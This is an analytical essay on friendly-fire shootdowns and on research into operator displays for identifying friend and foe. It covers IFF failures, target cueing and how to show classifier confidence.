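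Some invented figures show how much a failure of the ship's own receiver matters. Suppose 50 friendly aircraft and five enemy missiles are in the air, and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer. On average, one friendly aircraft and five missiles are silent, so five out of six silent tracks are hostile. If the receiver then fails, the operator still sees each silent track as "unknown", but all 50 friendly aircraft are now silent too, so 50 of the 55 silent tracks (91%) are friendly.

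A valid reply can change a track's label and also activate an interlock. The software then blocks any launch at the track while it carries a confirmed friendly identity, unless the crew deliberately overrides the block. This protects against a slip of the hand or a mistaken order. The crew needs the override because the software can attach a friendly aircraft's reply to an enemy's track when the two fly close together.

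But an interlock protects only the friends that the system has recognised. It would not have prevented any of the three shootdowns, because no console showed the victim as a confirmed friend. Blocking fire at every track that does not answer IFF whenever the system fails would leave the ship defenceless against missiles, which never answer. Requiring one more check before firing at such a track until IFF is restored seems a better compromise, if there is time.

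### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with data the ship's Aegis system had recorded.

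The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending civil IFF replies. It never sent a military reply, yet an operator reported one of the type the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty believed the operator had left the IFF equipment set to the area around the airport after the airliner moved away, so the reply attributed to the airliner probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

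Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The large shared screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Nothing indicated whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle.

Changing track numbers may have added to the confusion aboard USS Vincennes. The ship first gave the airliner the number 4474. The data link then matched this track with one that the frigate USS Sides was following as 4131, and Vincennes's track took that number. The system later gave 4474 to a descending US Navy aircraft far away. Roberts and Dotterway argued in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995) that this other aircraft probably contributed to the confusion. Anyone who looked up 4474 after the reassignment and read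 out the result would have given accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. This reconstruction is plausible, but it is hard to prove what each person typed and heard.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and gave more weight to stress and expectation as causes of the error. After the false report of a military reply, operators interpreted later information to fit their belief that a fighter was attacking, a tendency his report called "scenario fulfillment". The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The report still recommended improving the displays, including how they showed altitude. The accident also prompted years of Navy research on decisions under stress.

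The crew gave too much weight to an IFF reply and too little to the recorded climb, which helps explain why Puscas could cite Vincennes as a case of too much trust in automation and Boulanin and colleagues could cite it as a case of too little. Telling operators to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would have corrected one of these errors and made the other worse.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

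On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences expected retaliation.

According to the final report of Iran's accident investigators, published in March 2021, the crew had moved the unit about 100 metres and had not properly realigned it with north. This rotated its picture of the sky by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing northwest from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, received no answer, and fired without the permission that the procedures required. A second missile followed about half a minute later.

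Rotating a radar picture changes every direction by the same angle. With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft 10 kilometres away appears about 16 kilometres from its true position (2 × 10 × sin 52.5°). But its distance from the unit, its speed and its rate of climb remain correct, so nothing in the unit's own picture had to look inconsistent. The radar and the launcher were on the same vehicle and shared the error, so the missiles could still reach the aircraft.

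A console that compared its radar tracks with the positions airliners continuously transmit could have revealed the mistake, because every track would have been displaced by the same angle. A map of departure routes would have helped less, because the rotated display would have shown the airliner off its route, which could have made it look more suspicious.

Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account deserves some caution. In June 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reported that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but criticised Iran for leaving important questions unanswered and for keeping its airspace open. The misalignment explains why the airliner seemed to come from an unexpected direction, but not why the operator fired without permission.

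### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, local time. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another Super Hornet. Both jets were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out.

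The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had fired back with drones and cruise missiles. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) lists two air patrols, refuelling aircraft and a radar plane still in the air after the rest had landed. Air Force Times reports that people on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. When two "unknown" tracks approached, the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. The first jet was down to about 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

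IFF should have corrected the crew's belief, but Shukla reports that the ship's logs recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more failures and resets occurred in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on the symptoms, which included out-of-date replies on the screen, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match the network that ships and aircraft use to share radar data.

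Other sources of information were also unreliable. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the plane overhead had problems.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators on duty had taken over while the jets were returning and had not heard that the IFF equipment was failing. The previous watch knew about the fault, and it was recorded in a logbook. The published accounts leave open whether the consoles had a warning that the new operators overlooked.

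### Was there a way to stop the missiles?

Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging the first track. The strike group used "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders act unless a superior countermands them. This is management by exception with a ship's captain in place of the machine, and it has the same weakness. Shukla puts the announcement and the first launch in the same minute, one minute after the ship detected the jets, so a superior had only seconds to object.

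The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first. Around that time, according to Air Force Times, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had called a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was supervising for the strike group, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or didn't hear them. The crew tracked a third friendly jet without firing at it.

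The captain could therefore have refused either launch. It is less certain that anyone could have stopped a missile in flight. In US air-defence terminology, "hold fire" also requires the crew to keep missiles already launched from reaching the target, if technically possible. The published accounts describe no attempt to do so and do not establish that Gettysburg was able to. The Washington Times writes that the second missile "deactivated" before impact, which might suggest a command from the ship. But the jet's crew, accelerating to escape, saw the missile's motor burn out and watched it pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

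A Navy official told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems affected more than cruisers. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The repairs were not yet complete in December 2025, when TWZ quoted the official as saying the service was "on a path" to clearing the backlog. More reliable IFF will reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown. However, TWZ's account of the briefing does not mention a new warning for operators when IFF fails, and crews may be less prepared for failures that happen less often.

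### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Much less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026. CENTCOM stated in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during Iranian attacks, that all six crew members had ejected safely, and that the cause was under investigation. In late September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

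Officials have not confirmed whether the missiles came from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and adds that it was unclear whether the American jets had IFF switched on. If a fighter fired, the relevant display was in a cockpit, and the pilot may have been able to look at the target. The losses don't yet support any conclusion about interfaces. Neither does the loss of a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes CENTCOM's preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

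### Showing that a sensor has failed

| Case | Main problem with the information | Display change that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct altitude, shown without its trend; an IFF reply attached to the wrong aircraft | A climb or descent arrow beside the track; the origin of each reply |
| Flight 752 | Every direction wrong by the same angle | An automatic comparison with positions from outside the unit |
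| Gettysburg | IFF failing without the operators' knowledge | The condition of IFF beside each label that depends on it |

The categories overlap. The misaligned unit near Tehran also had a fault that its operator could not see, and Vincennes had one wrong piece of data among many correct ones. The distinction still helps designers because the remedies differ. A larger and clearer altitude display would not have helped the operator near Tehran, who could have read every number correctly and still been wrong about where the airliner was.

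A simple fault light would probably have done little on Gettysburg. At eleven failures a day, it would have come on about every two hours, and crews get used to alarms that frequent. The fault matters most when someone is about to act on a missing reply, so the label could change from "unknown" to something like "unknown: IFF unreliable since 22:10". The operator would then know that a missing reply meant little. The note should also stay on the screen after a reset until somebody confirms that replies are arriving normally, so that a new watch sees it.

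Intermittent faults are harder to detect than complete ones because the equipment may pass its own tests between failures. The console could check whether aircraft that are certainly friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, are answering. If none of them is, the fault is probably on the ship. In Bijsterbosch's air traffic experiment, people detected sensor failures better when the display made such connections explicit, but they took longer to respond. A crew with a minute to decide could probably accept some delay, but a crew with ten seconds might not have time to read the console's note.

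A crew that sees "IFF unreliable" for days may also make the opposite mistake and hold fire on a real missile. Gettysburg's strike group had shot at real missiles that same night. Nobody has published a count of how often crews with failing IFF correctly fired at a silent track.

### The case against the crews

The Navy puts much of the blame for the Gettysburg shootdown on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up insistently about a mistake). It does not mention equipment. The full investigation describes the equipment faults, but according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, it also found that operators across the strike group had enough information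 and time to prevent the shootdown. It concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given everything available to him.

Much evidence supports this view. The jets were flying a landing approach near their own carrier, and "multiple data points" indicated that they were friendly. The standing orders required working IFF, and the crew had reset it repeatedly without telling the strike group. A better display on Gettysburg alone would not have fixed the training either. TWZ reports that the ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Shukla, its crew had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and the slides left out the plan for the defensive patrols.

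The Vincennes case provides similar evidence. The captain of USS Sides followed the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat, so the available information could support the correct judgment. Unlike the Vincennes crew, however, his crew was not in the gun battle and had not convinced itself that it had seen a military transponder reply.

But having "sufficient information" somewhere in a strike group is a low standard for an interface. The approach controllers knew where the first jet was, and the previous watch knew about the IFF, but the people deciding whether to fire knew neither. The investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. A crew that has to collect facts from several ships and a logbook in about a minute will sometimes fail, even with good training.

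*Meaning-less Human Control* proposes that operators should understand a targeting system's known weaknesses before anyone considers them in control of it. Gettysburg's new watch did not meet that condition. A proper handover by the ship's officers could have met it, as could a console that showed the fault. The handover would have been easier to arrange, but it depended on a tired crew remembering to mention a problem that had become routine. The Navy's criticism is strongest on the hours before the launch, when the captain could have learned of the faults and reduced the risk. Consoles that automatically reported a failing IFF to the rest of the strike group would have given his superiors that chance too. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the responsibility. Air Force Times quotes him as writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk", including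 the condition of the equipment.

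## Experiments on aids for identifying friend and foe

Unlike the crew of USS Gettysburg, a tank gunner can usually see the target directly, but may still be unable to tell whose side it is on. In Garamone's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), an Army officer explains that soldiers' weapons can now hit targets too far away for them to identify. Friendly fire accounted for about 17% of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

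The main safeguard is the positive identification rule, which sets how certain a soldier has to be about a target's identity before attacking it. The rules-of-engagement card that US land forces carried in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. It gave no percentage or list of acceptable evidence. But knowing only that someone was not a known friend was not enough, because the person might be a civilian.

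### The aids

Question-and-reply devices adapt aircraft IFF to ground combat. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes one for US combat vehicles. When the gunner measures the range with a laser, the device sends the target an encrypted query. If a friendly vehicle answers, a light comes on in the gunner's sight within a second. If nothing answers, the device plays a voice message that the target is unknown. As in air defence, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is hostile.

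Maps of friendly positions, known as blue-force tracking, show where friendly units last reported themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reports that the system US ground troops used in Iraq in 2003 took several minutes to update other units' positions. In three minutes, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers 2.5 kilometres. In AFCEA's *Keeping Track Of the Blue Force*, a programme official says the system is not a true friend-or-foe device because its data are not in real time.

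The same official said that, as far as he knew, no unit with the equipment had been involved in a friendly-fire incident. But a Marine general complained in Route Fifty's *Apps don't avert friendly fire errors* (2003) that friendly-fire casualties had continued despite the tracking software. Both statements could be true if the accidents involved units without the equipment. Neither statement rests on a comparison of similar units with and without it, which an experiment can provide.

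Target cueing means marking a possible target on the display to draw the operator's attention. Armies use the term "aided target recognition" for the software that does this. A cue does not necessarily indicate whether the object is hostile. An identification prompt asks the operator on screen to state or confirm what the target is before the weapon will fire.

### Telling friend from foe, or just shooting less

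An aid can reduce friendly fire by helping people tell friend from foe, or merely by making them shoot less. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It uses the hit rate *H* (the share of enemies that people shoot) and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of friends that they shoot):

- sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- bias: *b* = ½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means that people can't tell friend from foe at all. A positive *b* means that they lean towards shooting, and a negative *b* that they lean towards holding fire. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the measure *c*.)

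*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022) provides real rates to start from. Forty US soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure in camouflage walk towards them and decided whether to shoot it or let it pass. Across all conditions, they judged 85% of enemies and 31% of friends to be enemies. The other two rows in this table are invented.

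| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the experiment | 85% | 31% | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| More cautious, no better at telling them apart | 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Better at telling them apart, no more cautious | 94% | 16% | 2.5 | +0.3 |

When operators are more cautious, they shoot nine fewer of every hundred friends but let seven more of every hundred enemies through. Both errors fall when operators' sensitivity improves, meaning they get better at telling friends from enemies. A test that counted only friendly-fire errors would show an improvement in both cases.

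The soldiers' error rates were high partly because the task was deliberately hard. The experimenters blended the two camouflage patterns, and the soldiers were wrong half the time on the most even blend. On the clearest patterns, they were wrong only 6.6% of the time, and they let an enemy pass more often than they shot a friend. Their bias towards shooting therefore came from the unclear cases, where a positive-identification rule would require them to hold fire.

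### Interrogators and maps

Bryant and Smith tested a rifle-mounted interrogator and a handheld map on 24 volunteers from a defence laboratory and nearby universities. In a modified computer game, each volunteer guarded a checkpoint while figures walked into view one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their uniforms, weapons and posture. The interrogator's light turned blue if the figure was a friend, and the map showed friends as blue dots. Volunteers in earlier trials had held back too much for fear of shooting friends, so the instructions now warned that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage.

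The volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one. Their sensitivity therefore rose, and the increase did not differ significantly between the two aids. Both aids also changed the volunteers' bias. They leaned towards holding fire without an aid, had almost no bias with the interrogator, and leaned towards shooting with the map. They still shot fewer friends with the map than without it, because the gain in sensitivity outweighed their greater readiness to fire.

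That readiness made sense in the game. Every figure was either a friend or an enemy and every friend's equipment worked, so an unlit light or an empty spot on the map proved that a figure was an enemy. On a street with civilians, the same readiness would violate the positive-identification rule.

In a second experiment, 24 more volunteers used a map delayed by ten seconds. They still shot more than 90% of enemies, but they shot far more friends than with an up-to-date map. This is probably because a friend at walking pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the map shows nobody at the friend's current position.

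Warning the volunteers about the delay made no measurable difference. The warned round always followed an unwarned one, so some volunteers may already have noticed the lag. Even so, they shot many more friends in the warned round than in the final round, when the map was up to date again. Someone who knows that a dot is ten seconds old still doesn't know where the friend has gone. A more useful map might draw a circle around each old dot to show how far the unit could have moved since its last report.

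Bryant and Smith found a strong shift in bias towards shooting and no significant change in average *d′*. But the volunteers' hit rate did not rise significantly, which suggests that the old positions also made them somewhat worse at telling friend from foe. If someone shoots 93% of enemies and 5% of friends, a shift in bias alone that raises the share of friends shot to 20% would also raise the share of enemies shot to 99%. The bias towards shooting with an up-to-date map is uncertain, because it did not recur in the second experiment.

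### What people miss when a cue helps them

A cue that works perfectly can still do harm by drawing attention away from everything else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this with eight soldiers and eight civilians, who searched images of hilly terrain projected around them for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and became a frame once the target was in view. Occasionally the images also contained a nuclear device, and the participants knew that reporting it took priority over everything else.

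The cues helped people detect the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device. This harm was somewhat smaller when the symbols lay over the matching place in the landscape than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display. Yeh (2000) later found in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that this narrowing of attention also depended on how reliable the cues were.

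*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of a simulated tank gunner, reports the more troubling result for weapons. Twenty students looked for ten enemy soldiers and ten civilians along each route while also controlling a robot and answering questions. A belt cued every enemy but no civilians by vibrating on the side facing the target, and sometimes a matching symbol appeared on the screen. With the cues, the students found more enemies and did better at their other tasks, but the share of civilians they noticed fell from 45% to 28%.

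Neither *d′* nor *b* measures this harm if an experimenter calculates them only from shots at enemies and friends. A gunner could identify every cued target correctly and still fire without knowing that a civilian was beside it. A test of a cueing system therefore also needs to count how many bystanders the operator noticed.

Gardony and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. The soldiers in their experiment also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window, and they did so about 88% of the time, whether the approaching figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no marking. But the civilian appeared in about 80% of the trials, always in one of four windows, so the soldiers had good reason to keep checking. Participants in the Illinois experiment had much less reason to expect a nuclear device. The two results are consistent if cues mainly make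 people miss things they aren't already looking for.

The style of the marking made no clear difference to how often the soldiers confused friend and enemy. This is unsurprising, because the box and the glow appeared around both, and around some civilians by mistake. The markings also did not help the soldiers spot the approaching figure sooner. The glow frustrated them more than having no marking, and several reported eye discomfort. These results give little reason to prefer the glow to a plain box, although designers had hoped a softer marking would distract people less.

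### When the cue is wrong

Cues can be in the wrong place, on the wrong object or missing. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) studied misplaced cues in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*. Twenty-nine soldiers used a simulated infrared sensor to find the one person holding a rifle in a line of unarmed people. Even a misplaced cue helped at the longest range, where soldiers succeeded within a minute in 71% of trials without a cue, 95% with a cue five degrees off and 99% with an accurate cue.

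The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a misplaced cue leads people to shoot the wrong person, because none of the unarmed people in the line held anything that looked like a rifle. The scoring also accepted any choice within 1.35 degrees of the armed person, so choosing a neighbour in a dense crowd could count as correct. A fairer test of identification would put the misplaced cue over someone carrying a tool or a camera.

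Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared false cues with missing ones. The 140 participants, students and online workers, clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland. The software sometimes put a tank symbol over a house for one group and left some tanks unmarked for the other. False symbols impaired performance much more. The group shown them missed more real tanks, although every tank had a symbol, and clicked on more houses. This is a loss of sensitivity, since a greater readiness to click would have reduced missed tanks.

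The harm was greatest for distant targets, where soldiers most need help. Participants seemed unaware of it, since both groups trusted the software about equally. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the experiment's design. At the lowest reliability, the group with false symbols had only nine tanks to find among 27 marked houses, while the other group had 36 tanks. People tend to miss rare targets more often, regardless of the software.

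The Army gunner study suggests the opposite. In its second experiment, 24 students used cues that were right 60% of the time. One version cued all ten enemies but gave eight false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten. In an analysis that combined data from both experiments, students found more enemies with the false-alarm version. They were also busy with a robot and a radio, so they had little attention left for finding uncued enemies, whereas Monfort and colleagues' participants had no other task and no time limit. The kind of error a designer should avoid may therefore depend on how busy the operator is.

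A cue can also show the machine's estimate of identity. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers did a version of the camouflage task with a threat estimate above the box, drawn as a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate had no clear effect on their overall error rate. But when figures with the clearest patterns started far away, it removed the soldiers' usual caution about calling them enemies.

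With the box alone, about 18% of those distant "enemies" were really friends, compared with an estimated 33% with the dots. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Still, the increase looks more like a change in bias than a gain in sensitivity, and it occurred where the soldiers could see least for themselves.

### Prompts that ask for evidence

An identification prompt could require the operator to select evidence for the target's identity, not just answer yes, before releasing the weapon. The options might include "weapon seen", "fired on us" and "observer's report". They would leave out "no reply" and "not on the map", so an operator who had only those reasons would have nothing to select.

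None of these experiments tested such a prompt. In the study by Graybeal and colleagues, a box with "Confirm" and "Cancel" appeared after each choice, but it did not ask for a reason, and it appeared in every condition, so its effect is unknown.

Any extra step might reduce friendly fire just by making people shoot less, so a useful test would need three versions of the same console: one with no prompt, one with a plain confirmation and one that requires operators to name their evidence. The plain confirmation should take as long as naming the evidence. If the evidence prompt reduced shots at friends only by also reducing shots at enemies, it would have made operators less willing to shoot without making them better at telling friend from foe. The test would also need to include civilians and friends with failed equipment, whom Bryant and Smith's game left out.

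The added delay would be a serious objection to the prompt. In the 2024 camouflage experiment, soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to decide, so a three-second prompt would nearly double the time before a shot. Operators might also learn to press the first item on the list without thinking. A test would have to run long enough for that habit to form and include targets for which the first item was plainly false.

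## Experiments on showing operators how confident the machine is

When a display labels a vehicle "90% hostile", the number comes from a classifier, software that has learned from examples to sort images or radar tracks into categories. The number looks like a measurement, such as a speed or a range, but it is calculated from scores that the classifier gives each category. A standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100%. The percentage for category *i* is e^(sᵢ), where sᵢ is its score, divided by the sum of the same term for every category. For example, scores of 2 for a tank, 1 for a truck and 0 for a bus become 67%, 24% and 9%.

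Unless the designers included a category for unfamiliar objects, the classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the vehicle types it was trained to recognize, even if the picture shows something else, such as a combine harvester. It may assign nearly all of that confidence to one type.

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. Of all the vehicles that a calibrated classifier labels hostile with 80% confidence, 80% are hostile. Testers check this by grouping cases with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to 100 images and gets 75 right, and assigns 60% to another 100 and gets 57 right. The gaps are 15 and 3 percentage points. Their average, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error, which here is 9 points.

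If one vehicle in 20 is hostile, software that labels every vehicle "5% hostile" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the probabilities separate hostile vehicles from the rest. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that a vehicle is hostile and *y* is 1 if it is hostile and 0 if not, so lower is better. The constant 5% scores 0.0475. An aid that correctly gave some vehicles a 50% chance of being hostile and the rest almost none, like the one in the next example, would score about 0.026.

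### A flag that is right half the time

Imagine an aid that flags 95% of hostile vehicles and 5% of all others. It watches 2,000 vehicles on each of two roads.

| | Road with 1 in 20 hostile | Road with 1 in 2 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 95 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 95 of 1,900 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 95% |

The aid works equally well on both roads. A flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so odds of 1 to 19 become even, and even odds become 19 to 1.

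It would be true to call this aid "95% accurate", but an operator on the first road could easily take that to mean that a flagged vehicle is 95% likely to be hostile. A better message would be "about half of flags here are right, assuming 1 vehicle in 20 is hostile". The display should state the assumption because it is an estimate that may be old or wrong. If intelligence staff can only say that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5 vehicles are hostile, a flag is right between 28% and 83% of the time, and the display should show that range.

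Repeated flags can also mislead operators. If a second flag on the same vehicle were independent of the first, it would raise the probability on the first road from 50% to 95%. But if a shadow caused the first flag, the same camera will probably flag it again, so the second flag may barely raise the probability.

### When conditions change

If only the share of hostile vehicles changes, an analyst can redo the calculation. Snow, fog and camouflage are harder to correct for because they change how often the aid itself is right. If, in snow, the aid flags only 70% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 20% of others, a flag on the first road is right 16% of the time, but the display still shows 50%. On the second road, a flag is right 78% of the time, but the display still shows 95%.

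Ovadia and colleagues tested this kind of change in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), using increasingly distorted images. Calibration worsened as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. An enemy can also cause such a change on purpose, for example by moving troops in civilian pickup trucks after the army has collected its test images.

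One remedy is for the software to show how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) describes a commander choosing between three routes. For each route, the software shows percentages for "safe", "dangerous" and "uncertain", which start at 78%, 20% and 2% for Route A. When a surveillance camera films something that its neural network can't interpret (a synchronised dance), the uncertain percentage rises, and the software identifies the camera data as the reason. A person can then go and look. This works only if the software detects that the scene is unusual, which it may not do when a vehicle is disguised well enough to look ordinary.

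### Telling operators how reliable an aid is

The simplest information to give an operator is how often the aid has been right overall. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with 24 participants in a simulated battlefield, using a rifle-mounted interrogator like the one in Bryant and Smith's later experiments. But some friends' equipment didn't answer the interrogator, so a soldier the aid called "unknown" was an enemy 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. The experimenters told only half of the participants these percentages.

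*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes the Canadian research project behind the experiment and explains how the team measured reliance. They calculated how ready to shoot an ideal participant would be, given the share of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, and compared that with what participants did. Participants who knew the aid's reliability came closer to the ideal, while the others had difficulty estimating its reliability. Participants relied on the aid according to how much they trusted it, and their trust did not always match its accuracy.

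Knowing that 80% of "unknown" figures are enemies helps an operator decide how cautious to be in general, but it doesn't show which figures are the other 20%. Operators also can't know the number unless somebody discloses it. Greg Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, that people don't want to reveal how reliable such systems are "because that's sensitive information".

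Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the aid's reliability on the display, where it could change during use. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a pattern that breaks up as reliability falls, and tested each both combined with the identity symbol and separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display was combined with the identity symbol. They also told friend from foe better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which used brief views of still scenes, the mesh had this advantage only at lower reliability levels. The mesh may have helped because it takes less effort to read and leaves more attention for the target, but the experiments did not establish this.

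The participants described above were playing a computer game. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds while wearing goggles that dimmed their view and using an identification aid that worked either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability made a significant difference, so reliability seems to matter with real rifles too.

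### Confidence that changes from case to case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a continually updated display of a system's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator while ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses. A neural network advised the pilots which kind of icing they had. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence.

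The pilots who were shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is probably the best evidence for showing confidence, since the participants were professionals and the display changed what they did as well as what they believed. But a pilot can feel the aircraft's handling get worse and try the opposite response, whereas a weapon operator who fires on bad advice may not learn of the mistake until the missile reaches its target.

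*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested 445 people online on civilian tasks. They read short descriptions of individuals and made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw the AI's confidence in it. Seeing the prediction made people considerably more accurate, and seeing the confidence as well added a smaller improvement that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seeing the AI's confidence also brought people's confidence in their own answers closer to how often they were right. It did not make them take longer to answer, although they were under no time pressure.

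The study deliberately tested a best case. The researchers knew the right answers and used Brier scores to check the confidence estimates before showing them. They write that producing the estimates this way without those answers "would be reckless and naive". Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that weapon crews often don't get.

Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's confidence were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by copying the AI's answers. Marusich and colleagues point out that people and AI had the same information, and that people are more likely to add something when they have information the AI lacks. For a weapon crew, that might be a radio call or a flight plan. Low confidence would then be most useful as a prompt to look for such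 information.

### Numbers, words, colours and blur

The vehicle with a 50% chance of being hostile could appear on a display in several ways:

| Format | What the operator might see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Hostile: 50%" | It looks more exact than the estimate behind it |
| Word | "Possibly hostile" | Two operators attach different probabilities to "possibly" |
| Colour | An amber symbol | The designer's cut-offs put unlike cases together |
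| Blurred icon | A partly dissolved hostile symbol | The operator takes it for a weak radar return |
| Ranked alternatives | "Hostile 50, civilian truck 40, friendly 10" | The first item attracts too much attention |
| "Unknown" | A neutral symbol | It hides the difference between weak evidence and none |

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, asked people to identify radar contacts as friendly or hostile. One group saw icons that became more blurred as the identification became less certain, a second saw the same icons with numerical probabilities, and a third saw clear icons with numerical probabilities. People who saw only the blurred icons did as well as the others on some measures and better on the rest, so they could evidently understand the blurring without numbers.

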